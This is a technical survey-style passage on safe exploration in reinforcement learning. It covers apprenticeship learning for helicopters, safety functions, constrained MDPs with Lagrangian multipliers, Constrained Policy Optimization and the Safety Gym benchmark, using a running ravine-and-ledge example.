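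The simulator also counted it as a crash when the recordings contained too little relevant data to make a prediction, ending the flight and subtracting 50,000 points. This penalty gave the learner a strong incentive to stay within the conditions the pilot had covered, which it could learn without breaking anything.

On its first real flight, the learned controller kept the helicopter stable and hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha. The team also used it to fly three manoeuvres from the hardest class of an American competition for remote-controlled helicopters, including one that required flying backwards around a triangle. In 2004 Ng and another team published a learned controller that could fly a helicopter upside down.

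### Demonstrations in place of exploration

A few minutes of ordinary flight can't cover everything a helicopter might do. Theoretical work at the time suggested filling the gaps through deliberate exploration. The best-known algorithm, E³ by Kearns and Singh, sends the agent to states where its model is still poor until the model is accurate everywhere the agent can reach. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this would send a helicopter into states that lead to a crash. They had already lost a helicopter to exploration by a human pilot, who moved the control sticks back and forth through their full range to see what the machine could do. The rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

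They argued that with a teacher's demonstration no deliberate exploration is necessary. Their method is a loop:

1. A teacher performs the task several times while the program records the states and actions.
2. The program fits a model to all the data it has so far.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected return in that model.
4. It tests this policy on the real machine. If the average score is about as good as the teacher's, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and returns to step 2.

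Abbeel and Ng proved that with high probability the loop ends with a policy nearly as good as the teacher's or better. They also proved that the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof covers problems with finitely many states, and a class of continuous systems that includes a helicopter model Ng had used in 2004.

With enough demonstrations, the model is accurate in the situations the teacher usually encounters, and later data can't make it less accurate there. The program could always choose the teacher's policy, so any other policy it chooses must perform at least as well in the model. If that policy then does clearly worse than the teacher's on the real machine, the model must have been wrong about some situation the policy encountered, and the failed test provides data about that situation. Since each situation needs only a limited amount of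 data, the program can't keep failing in this way forever.

A polynomial bound can still be too large to be practical. A tiny problem might have ten states, two actions and ten steps per run, with each step earning at most 1 point. By the formula in the proof, being 95% sure of coming within 1 point of the teacher would take about 17 trillion demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and the 2003 controller flew with less than six minutes of training data.

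The guarantee also limits only the number of unsuccessful rounds, not the damage, and a round may be unsuccessful because the helicopter crashed. Abbeel and Ng based their case for safety on experience. None of the dozens of policies they had flown had ever jerked the helicopter about as the pilot had, since jerky flying rarely helps a policy perform well.

Suppose a teacher at the ravine demonstrates the long way, which is worth 80 points, and the program has no data about the ledge. If its model assumes that unfamiliar paths are bad, the program copies the teacher and stops exploring. If the model assumes that the ledge is fine, the program tests it. Twenty test trips would wreck one robot on average and score about 95 points each. Because that is higher than the teacher's score, the program would stop exploring and keep using the ledge.

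Demonstrations remained central to helicopter research, and by 2010 Abbeel and other colleagues had used them to teach helicopters aerobatics.

### When damage becomes unavoidable

Abbeel and Ng's loop has no way to stop a test that is going wrong. To do that, a program must recognise danger before the damage happens. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2008 paper from Siemens, set out definitions for this:

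- A transition from one state to the next is **fatal** if its reward is below a chosen threshold.
- A state is **supercritical** if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition from there.
- A state is **critical** if the agent can still avoid damage for certain, but at least one available action could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are **safe**.

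They tested these ideas on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel means more power, but it can also cause a "humming" in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine if it gets too strong. At each step the controller can raise the fuel level f by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h and the reward then follow from the new fuel level:

new h = the larger of 2f × h and f/5

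reward = 4f² − [(new h − f/5) / 5]²

A reward below −1 is fatal. Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 4. The reward for reaching this state is about 2.7. Even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 6.8 and then 10.9, and the reward falls to 1.1 and then −2.0. Every other combination of actions is also fatal by the second step. Failure is therefore unavoidable while the reward is still high, and an agent that looks only at the current reward would detect the danger too late.

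The learner has two kinds of protection. One is a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a certain action and then handed over to a backup policy. The agent explores only actions for which this estimate is acceptable. The other is the backup policy itself, which takes over when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state and steers it back to familiar ones. Many plants already have a controller that could do this job. If not, the agent can learn one from recorded data with a modified form of Q-learning's goal:

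Q(s, a) = the lowest, over all possible next states s′, of min { r, maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) }

Heger's worst-case criterion adds up the rewards on the worst possible run, but this rule uses only the lowest single reward. A high reward earlier or later therefore can't make up for a fatal one.

Hans and colleagues also had the agent explore gradually. It tried all the actions that seemed safe in its starting state, then all those in the states it had just discovered, and so on. In one experiment, the backup policy was a hand-written rule that raised the fuel if it was at 0.4 or below and otherwise lowered it. In another, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 recorded steps by a teacher. The agent caused no fatal transition in either experiment, and it collected enough data to learn the best possible policy, with an average reward of 1.166. The learned backup policy was less reliable than the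 hand-written rule, so the agent treated more actions as unsafe and explored a smaller area.

The turbine suits this method because its reward falls as the humming builds up, so the safety function can extrapolate from mild humming to dangerous humming. The ledge gives no such warning, since every crossing goes perfectly until one ends in a fall. If the designer defines a fall as fatal and tells the robot about the risk, the ledge is off limits however small the risk, as it is under Heger's criterion.

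Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate the safety function's errors and how to handle states described by many numbers. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) presented an approach that doesn't need a safety function for the whole environment.

### Calling the teacher

García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used unfamiliarity as a simpler sign of danger. Their algorithm, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning), needs a teacher that performs the task safely but not very well, such as a hand-written controller.

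The program keeps a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimate of the return from that state. It treats a state as known if the nearest stored state is within a distance θ (theta), and unknown otherwise. In the helicopter experiments, θ was 0.3. If the current state differs from the nearest stored state by 0.2 in two of its 12 numbers and matches in the rest, the distance is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so the state is known. If both differences were 0.3, the distance would be about 0.42 and the state would be unknown. García and Fernández based θ on the average distance the system moves in one step under the teacher's control.

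In the first stage, the program learns to copy the teacher:

1. If the current state is known, the program takes the action stored with the nearest case.
2. If the state is unknown, the teacher chooses the action, and the program stores it as a new case.
3. When the memory is full, the program deletes the cases it has used least.

The program does most of the flying itself as its memory fills up, so it calls the teacher in the situations that its own small errors lead to. When García and Fernández instead just recorded the teacher for 100 flights, they collected 600,000 cases, but the resulting policy kept crashing the helicopter. The interactive method needed fewer than 50,000 cases and produced a policy that didn't crash.

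In the second stage, the program tries to improve on the teacher by adding a small random change to each stored action. The designer sets the typical size of these changes with a parameter σ (sigma). If a change takes the system into an unknown state, the teacher takes over until the state is known again. After each run, the program compares the total reward with its best so far and learns from the run only if the two are within about 5%. If they are, it stores the new states together with the teacher's actions. It also replaces an old action with the changed version if that step went better than expected.

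#### Results with a simulated helicopter

The helicopter had to hover near a fixed point in changing wind for 6,000 steps. It counted as crashed if it drifted more than 20 metres away, moved faster than 5 metres per second, tilted more than 30 degrees from its target or spun too fast. A perfect flight would score 0. The teacher scored about −78,000 per flight, and the program's copy of the teacher scored about −85,000.

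García and Fernández then ran 5,000 flights at each setting, repeated this ten times and compared the results with those of the algorithm that had won a helicopter competition in 2009:

| Method | Average score per flight | Crashes during learning |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL, medium changes (σ = 0.0009) | −36,000 | none |
| PI-SRL, large changes (σ = 0.009) | −15,100 | few |
| Competition winner | −14,300 | significantly more |

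Medium changes more than halved the losses without a crash. The program came close to the best known performance only with larger changes, which crashed some helicopters. Still larger changes led to more crashes and no better flying. García and Fernández also adapted Geibel and Wysotzki's method to this task, and it took about 3,000 flights to learn which states were risky. The adapted method had more crashes and worse scores than PI-SRL.

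The right σ differs from task to task. García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny value and raising it until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage. In simulation this does no physical damage, but with a real helicopter the operator might learn that σ is too high when the helicopter crashes.

#### Familiar is not the same as safe

García and Fernández assume that the teacher's usual states are harmless and that similar actions in similar states have similar results. At the ravine, if the teacher always goes the long way, the ledge counts as unknown, and the teacher takes over if the robot wanders onto it. But if the teacher has crossed the ledge a few times without falling, every point on it counts as known. The program then rates the risk there as zero, and the robot falls on 5% of its crossings.

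Conditions can also change after training. In another experiment, García and Fernández trained a simulated car to park and then tripled the noise in its steering. The car, which had previously parked without a collision, kept hitting the walls even with σ set to 0, because the noise alone took it beyond the known states. They also warn that accidents are unavoidable if the known region borders on error states, as it would for a robot that has learned to drive along a cliff.

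### Being able to return

In PI-SRL, the designer can raise or lower the risk by changing σ, but can't set a limit on the probability of disaster. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, offered a way to set such a limit without a list of error states or a teacher. They compared their method with skiing, where a careful person avoids a valley with no lift back up.

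Most theories of exploration assume that a problem is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In an ergodic world every mistake is eventually reversible. Physical machines rarely live in such a world, because no sequence of commands will repair a crashed helicopter. Since there is nearly always some tiny chance of disaster, Moldovan and Abbeel didn't demand certainty. They required that the robot be able to get home with at least a chosen probability δ (delta):

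P( robot reaches s₀ | it follows π_o until time T, then π_r ) ≥ δ

- s₀ is the home state.
- π_o is the outward policy, which the robot follows while exploring.
- T is the moment when someone recalls the robot. It is random, so the robot must be ready at any time.
- π_r is the policy it follows to get back. The outward policy is safe if there is at least one return policy that meets the condition.

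The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about how the world works. The robot chooses the policy that explores best among those that meet the condition.

A robot that falls into the ravine can't get back, so crossing the ledge once leaves it a 95% chance of getting home, assuming the way back is safe. Any δ above 0.95 rules out always taking the ledge, but choosing at random between the ledge and the other route may still be acceptable. With δ at 0.97, the robot can take the ledge on 60% of trips, because 60% of the 5% risk is 3%. Its average return is then 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89.

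#### Three tempting shortcuts

Moldovan and Abbeel gave counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. The most obvious definition labels each state or action as safe or unsafe. It fails because safety depends on the whole policy, including how often the robot uses the ledge. If δ is 0.9, two crossings are acceptable (0.95² ≈ 0.90) and three are not (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

The same return policy also has to work in enough of the worlds that the robot considers possible, because a robot can know that a way back exists without knowing which way it is. Suppose a valley has two exits and exactly one is open, but the robot can't tell which. If it picks the wrong exit and can't turn round, it is stuck even though there was a way out.

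Finally, planning only with its average model can make the robot underestimate the risk of getting stuck. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens or never opens, and the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that it opens. In the average model, the gate opens on 80% of attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is almost certain to get through. But it actually has a 20% chance of being locked out for good.

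#### A calculation that errs on the safe side

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They translated 3SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, into a problem about a robot getting home. In 3SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list is met, and each condition can be met in three ways. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion combinations of values. In the translation, each condition becomes a stretch of path with three parallel routes, and the variables determine which routes are open. The robot has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination leaves a route open in every stretch. A method that could always tell whether a safe policy exists could therefore also solve the puzzle.

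They therefore replaced the true probability of return with a lower estimate that a computer can calculate quickly. It uses the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the robot is uncertain. For a move that either always works or never does, with probability p that it works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). For the gate, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If v is the estimated chance of getting home from in front of the gate, then:

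v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32

The equation includes 0.2 × v because a robot that fails to get through can try again. Its solution is v = 0.6, whereas the true chance of success is 0.8 and the average model alone gives 1. The estimate is too pessimistic, putting the chance of failure at 40% instead of 20%, but it is never dangerously optimistic.

The program then finds the best return policy and the estimated chance of getting home from every state. Next, it looks for the outward policy that gathers the most information while keeping the average of those chances, less a penalty for uncertainty on the way out, at δ or above. Both steps are standard problems that linear programming can solve. The robot makes one move, updates its model with what it sees, and repeats both steps.

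#### Grids and Mars

In the first experiments, a simulated robot explored a grid in which every square had a random height from 1 to 5. It could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see only adjacent squares. An ordinary explorer headed for wherever there was most to discover and soon got stuck in a pit. The safe explorer did not enter a low square until it had seen a way out. In one test, the robot would be able to return from a move unless an unseen square had one particular height out of the five possible, so the move was 80% safe. With δ at 1, the robot stayed away, although there was much more to see on that side, but it made the move when δ was low enough.

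On randomly generated grids, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the map than the ordinary explorers did. The usual trade-off between safety and learning disappeared because robots that fell into a pit could not learn anything more.

Moldovan and Abbeel then simulated a rover on real height data from a region of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, and it made 15,000 moves. They measured how much its observations reduced the uncertainty of the height map:

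| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |

Without a safety requirement, the rover quickly got stuck in a crater. It did as badly with a 98% requirement when it calculated its chances from the average model. Rovers with a valid requirement again showed the trade-off, exploring much more when δ was lower. The results come from a single stretch of terrain, so the exact figures could easily differ elsewhere.

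The published algorithm also treats the rover's current position as its new home every time it plans, so the guarantee applies to each plan and not to the whole expedition. If 35 plans in a row each carried the full 2% risk allowed, the chance of getting back to the original starting point could fall to about half (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

The definition also depends on what the state includes. In these experiments the state was essentially the rover's location, so a robot that knocked someone over could still meet the definition by driving back to where it started. If the state includes everything around the robot, breaking a vase makes the original state unreachable, but so does leaving a footprint. A designer who wants to protect people or property still has to decide which changes matter.

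Planning again after every move takes a lot of computation. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an algorithm that offers similar guarantees that the robot can return, but with less computation. It starts from a few places that the designer knows are safe and cautiously expands that set. The method assumes that every action has a predictable result, which suits a slow rover better than a helicopter in the wind.

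### The 2015 survey

By 2015 there were enough methods to classify, and a survey by García and Fernández proposed sorting them by which part of ordinary reinforcement learning they change.

One branch changes the objective, using worst-case criteria, measures that weigh risk against return, constraints, or a few other criteria from finance. The other branch keeps the usual objective and changes how the agent explores. Most of its methods use outside knowledge. The designer can start the learner off with examples, derive a policy from demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng did, or provide a teacher. In some methods with a teacher, including PI-SRL, the learner asks for help, and in others the teacher decides when to step in. A few methods in the exploration branch use a measure of risk to set how likely the agent is to try each action.

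The branches overlap, as the survey acknowledges, because an agent with a different objective also explores differently. For example, the survey lists Moldovan and Abbeel's work under constraints, in the branch for changed objectives, although the whole purpose of that work is to make exploration safe.

The classification doesn't distinguish methods by how much protection they give. Q̂-learning and Moldovan and Abbeel's method are in the same branch, but a robot using Q̂-learning has to fall off the ledge before it learns to avoid it. Someone choosing a method for an expensive machine would need to know whether the method protects the machine during learning, and whether anyone has proved that it does.

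The survey's overview table also omits some important work. The introduction cites Hans and colleagues, but the table does not include their distinction between critical and supercritical states. It also leaves out Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov method, which guarantees safety by restricting the available actions. Two projects from 2011 and 2012, which Moldovan and Abbeel had cited, are missing too. In these projects, control engineers calculated a safe region for a machine and let it learn only inside that region.

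## From the 1990s to 2026: a budget for damage

Choosing a penalty for damage is largely guesswork. Designers often find it easier to say how much damage is acceptable, such as a fall on 1% of trips at the ravine. Geibel and Wysotzki built such a limit into their algorithm in 2005, but it covered only the chance that a run ends in an error state. Constrained Markov decision processes, whose theory was largely in place by the end of the 1990s, let a designer set a budget for anything countable, such as collisions, overheated motors or seconds spent too close to a person.

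### Reward and cost in separate accounts

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary MDP with an extra signal called the cost. After every step the agent receives a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The goal is to:

maximise J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ d

- J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π.
- J_c(π) is its expected total cost, added up over a run in the same way as the rewards.
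- d is the budget, which the designer chooses.

A problem can have a separate budget for each kind of damage. In the pole-balancing experiments of 1985, a heavier penalty for one kind of mistake led to more mistakes of another kind. Separate budgets rule this out, because a robot can't make up for extra collisions by keeping its motors cool.

If the designer knows all the probabilities and the problem is small enough, linear programming can find the best policy. For the ravine, let x₁ be the share of trips on the ledge and x₂ the share on the long way. A fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, so the program is:

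maximise 95x₁ + 80x₂, where x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 0.05x₁ ≤ 0.01

The answer is x₁ = 0.2. This is the familiar plan of taking the ledge at random on one trip in five, which averages 83 points. A larger problem needs one variable for each state-action pair.

This robot keeps tossing its coin even when it has nothing left to learn, but a good policy needs very little such randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proved, for a class of finite problems with K limits on average cost, that the best policy never has to randomise in more than K states. A robot with one budget and thousands of states may therefore need to toss a coin in only one of them. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) gave a similar result for discounted rewards.

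Deep learning researchers usually credit the framework to Eitan Altman. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998), he gave conditions under which the original linear program and its "dual" have the same optimal value. Solving the dual gives the right penalty for each cost, such as 300 in the ravine example, instead of the right policy.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

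A learning robot doesn't know the probabilities, so nobody can write down its linear program. It can still use the Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost in one score:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d]

The number λ (lambda) is the multiplier. While it stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The algorithm then adjusts the multiplier as it goes along:

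1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Replace λ with λ + α [J_c(π) − d], or with 0 if the result is negative.
3. Improve the policy, using r − λc as the reward.
4. Repeat.

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. It can't go below 0, because a negative multiplier would reward damage. The step size α sets how fast the multiplier changes.

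Suppose the ravine robot starts with λ = 0, uses α = 1,100, measures its costs exactly, and always learns the best route for the current λ. When it takes the ledge, its cost is 0.05, which is 0.04 over budget, so λ rises by 44. When it takes the long way, its cost is 0.01 under budget, so λ falls by 11.

| Round | Multiplier during the round | Route | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0, rising to 264 | Ledge | +44 each time |
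| 8 | 308 | Long way | −11 |
| 9 | 297 | Ledge | +44 |
| 10 to 13 | 341, falling to 308 | Long way | −11 each time |
| 14 | 297 | Ledge | +44 |

From round 9 on, the robot repeats a cycle of one round on the ledge and four on the long way. It takes the ledge in 20% of rounds, the same share as in the linear program's solution, and the designer did not have to know the chance of a fall or guess a penalty.

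The multiplier keeps crossing 300, the break-even penalty, at which every mixture of the two routes scores the same. That penalty doesn't determine the 20% mixture, but it does show how much the score would rise if the limit were raised. Raising it from 1% to 2% would let the robot take the ledge on 40% of trips, for an extra 3 points (300 × 0.01).

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that this works for the score in general. Each multiplier has a highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach, and the lowest of these values equals the best return possible within the budget, provided the agent can choose from a broad enough class of policies. At the ravine, the highest Lagrangian falls as 95 − 0.04λ until the multiplier λ reaches 300, then rises as 80 + 0.01λ, so its lowest value is 83. Finding the right multipliers is then a convex problem with one unknown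 per budget, and any local minimum is also the global minimum. For neural networks, the result holds approximately if the network is flexible enough.

The theorem concerns the score, not the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. The ravine is another such case.

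### What an average permits

A limit of 1% applies to each trip, so the risk of a fall grows with the number of trips. At that limit, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in 100 trips and 95% in 300. An owner with 1,000 robots that each make one trip a day could lose about ten a day without exceeding the budget.

An average can also hide a few terrible runs among many good ones. Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed an average of two bumps into shelves per shift. It would meet this limit exactly if it had no bumps in 98 shifts and 100 bumps in each of the next two. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists other kinds of limit besides the expected total, including one on the probability that a run's total stays under a threshold. A rule that 99% of shifts must have at most five bumps would exclude this robot. A designer can also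 limit the average cost over the worst runs, called the conditional value at risk.

Discounting can loosen a budget without the designer noticing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a fall at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a fall, so a discounted budget of 1% would permit such falls on 2.7% of runs. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, describe how to choose the cost so that the budget limits the chance of damage. A robot that leaves a safe region at any time in its first T steps incurs a discounted cost of at least γᵀ, so if the expected cost is no more than p × γᵀ, the chance of leaving is no more than p. With γ = 0.99, T = 100 and p = 1%, the budget has to be 0.0037.

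### Deep learning and safe exploration

In the mid-2010s, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning began to master Atari games, Go and simulated walking. Nearly all of this took place in simulators or games, so crashes did not matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, asked what would happen as such systems moved into the real world. It included safe exploration among its problems and described it as arguably the most studied of them.

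"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) criticized the standard exploration rules, including epsilon-greedy and R-max, which treats every untried action as if it were excellent. Newer methods that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could be even worse, because a consistently bad plan can do more harm than scattered random moves. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify the safer option. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

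Engineers could already prevent some accidents with hand-written rules, for instance by programming a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows them all. A system that runs a power grid could fail in far more ways than anyone can list.

Earlier work on robots contained precedents for most of the paper's remedies, such as measures of risk, demonstrations, simulators and trusted policies that can rescue the learner. A person could also approve risky actions, but a robot may act too often or too fast for that. The paper mentioned cost limits only in passing, in discussing how to keep exploration within bounds. It noted that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks, and it called for a varied set of test environments in which careless exploration causes harm in different ways.

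### Constrained policy optimization

A year later, Achiam, Held and colleagues brought cost budgets to neural networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). A self-adjusting multiplier ensures only that the policy at the end of training meets the budget. They wanted every policy during training to meet it too.

Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. It runs the current policy, π_k, and uses the recorded rewards and costs to estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse it is than what the policy does on average in that state. There is one advantage for reward, A_r, and another for cost, A_c. CPO then looks for the new policy π with the highest average A_r that satisfies two conditions:

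J_c(π_k) + average A_c / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ

The left side of the upper condition is the predicted cost of the new policy. Dividing by 1 − γ turns an average per step into a discounted total. The prediction relies on states that the old policy visited, but a very different policy might reach states where nobody has measured the cost. The lower condition therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one, inside a "trust region" of size δ (delta).

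Suppose the ravine robot starts by taking the ledge on 1% of trips. With δ = 0.01, the first update can raise that share to about 2.7%. Later updates raise it to 20%, where the predicted cost reaches the budget. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch for each update instead of adjusting it slowly, so the robot doesn't swing back and forth between the routes.

#### The bound and its size

Achiam and colleagues proved that after each update:

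J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state, in absolute value. The policy can exceed its budget by at most the second term.

That term can be very large. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 140. If an unsafe step costs 1, the highest discounted cost any policy can have is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules out no policy. To bring the term down to 1 with the same ε, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and learning would hardly progress. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably never exceeds the budget, but they chose the trust region because they expected that update's steps to be too small in practice.

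Even the weaker bound assumes that the program solves each update exactly, which is impractical for a network with thousands of adjustable numbers. CPO instead assumes that return and cost change in a straight line near the current policy. Suppose the current cost is 20, the budget is 25, and the straight-line estimate for the next policy is exactly 25. If the true curve bends upwards, the next policy's actual cost might be 27. The advantages are also estimated from a limited number of runs, so they contain random errors.

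After calculating a step, CPO shortens it until the algorithm's own estimates meet the conditions. If the policy is so far over budget that no allowed step would fix it, CPO ignores the reward for one update and only reduces the cost. The team also added a safety margin by counting both being in an unsafe state and the predicted chance of entering one soon towards the cost.

#### Experiments

The tests used three simulated bodies: a point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a narrower area. In the other, which only the point and the ant attempted, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in all the experiments.

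An agent with a self-adjusting multiplier usually met the limit in the end but often exceeded it first. The ant stayed roughly within its budget until it learned to run, at around update 350, when its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In the point's two tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the reward.

With fixed penalties, the results depended heavily on the penalty's size. With a penalty of 1, the circling ant broke its safety limit by a wide margin, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

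### Safety Gym

In November 2019 OpenAI released the kind of test suite that Amodei and colleagues had asked for. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, described the suite and proposed constraints as the field's standard way to express safety.

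Like Geibel and Wysotzki, they preferred a limit to a penalty because a limit states the requirement directly. A robot can also be safe enough that lowering the cost further brings little benefit, and a budget marks that point. A rule such as "do not hit people" applies whatever a robot is building, so a cost function should carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward function.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a point, a small car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each can drive or walk to a series of goals, press buttons, or push a box. Depending on the task, the robot has to keep away from marked danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, the wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every run, so a robot can't memorise a safe path. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments, and nine more have no dangers.

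An unsafe step costs 1, whatever the robot did. In the experiments each run lasted 1,000 steps and the budget was 25, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. The team compared CPO with two common algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and with versions of both that use a self-adjusting multiplier. The table shows averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's results set to 1:

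| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The algorithms with a multiplier roughly kept to the budget, and CPO did not. CPO earned a higher return, but the team's rules rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. The result contradicted the 2017 paper, although Achiam co-wrote both.

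Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and concluded that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that had given CPO a safety margin, which probably made CPO look worse. They tuned each algorithm's settings by hand and trained only three times per environment, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

All the algorithms that achieved safety earned much less reward as a result. With Doggo, PPO earned no reward when it had to stay within the budget, and TRPO earned about 5% of what PPO earned without a budget. Doggo could learn to walk, and the simpler robots could learn to avoid hazards, but none of the algorithms taught Doggo to do both at once.

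### After Safety Gym

OpenAI later stopped maintaining Safety Gym. In 2023 Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which runs on current software. It adds tasks with speed limits, tasks for several robots at once, and tasks in which a robot sees only camera images. Safety Gym had given its robots readings of the distance to each kind of object, which a real robot would first have to work out. Safety-Gymnasium also came with a library of 16 algorithms, so researchers no longer had to write their own versions of competing methods, where details such as CPO's missing safety margin can change a comparison.

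The methods of 2025 and 2026 still resemble those of 2017 and 2019. *CSPO* (2026) groups its comparison algorithms into four families: those with a self-adjusting multiplier, a variant that also penalises cost more directly, penalty methods, and trust-region methods such as CPO. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's updates.

Other recent papers test their algorithms on very different problems, so their results are hard to rank against one another. Mestres and colleagues used navigation and the familiar task of balancing a pole on a cart. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* used Safety Gym, another simulated suite and, unlike Mestres and colleagues, a physical robot.

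A more basic objection to budgets is that someone has to write the cost function, and a robot can stay within its budget while doing harm that the function leaves out. Ray and colleagues replied that programs can learn costs from human judgments, as they already learn rewards.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Safety-Gymnasium, did this for language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on those predictions as its reward. In Safe RLHF, people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the two sets of judgments were used to train a reward model and a cost model. The language model then learned to maximise the reward while a self-adjusting multiplier kept the average cost under a limit, so nobody had to decide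 in advance how much helpfulness was worth a given amount of harm. As at the ravine, the limit applies to an average, so many harmless answers can offset a harmful one.

### Damage during learning

According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms for CMDPs, including CPO, are safe only once they have finished learning. The ravine robot with the self-adjusting multiplier spent its first seven rounds on the ledge. If each round is 100 trips, those seven rounds wreck 35 robots on average, while the budget allows for seven.

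The totals in Safety Gym are much larger. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, so even one that stayed within its budget from the start could take 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues considered such damage unavoidable for standard algorithms that learn without a model or a memory of past runs.

#### Violations that cancel out

In theoretical work, researchers often measure an algorithm's safety by adding up how far it goes over budget in each round. It matters a great deal whether rounds under budget count as negative:

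- **With cancellation:** add up J_c(π) − d over all rounds.
- **Without cancellation:** add up J_c(π) − d over only those rounds in which it is positive.

In each five-round cycle at the ravine, the round on the ledge is 0.04 over budget and the other four are each 0.01 under it. A cycle adds nothing to the total if rounds under budget can cancel rounds over it, but otherwise every cycle adds 0.04, without limit. The stricter measure, which doesn't allow cancellation, is more realistic because later safe rounds don't repair a wrecked robot.

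In 2020 Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta asked whether algorithms with a self-adjusting multiplier could do well by the stricter measure. Müller and colleagues proved in 2024 that they can, if the designer adds terms that damp the swings. The average violation per run then shrinks towards zero even when safe runs can't offset unsafe ones, but it may shrink very slowly. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that under the earlier analysis the number of runs needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε¹⁴. Halving the error could therefore take about 16,000 times as many runs. Their own analysis reduces the exponent to 6, which lowers that multiple to 64. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and practical learning may be much faster.

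#### Which policy to use afterwards

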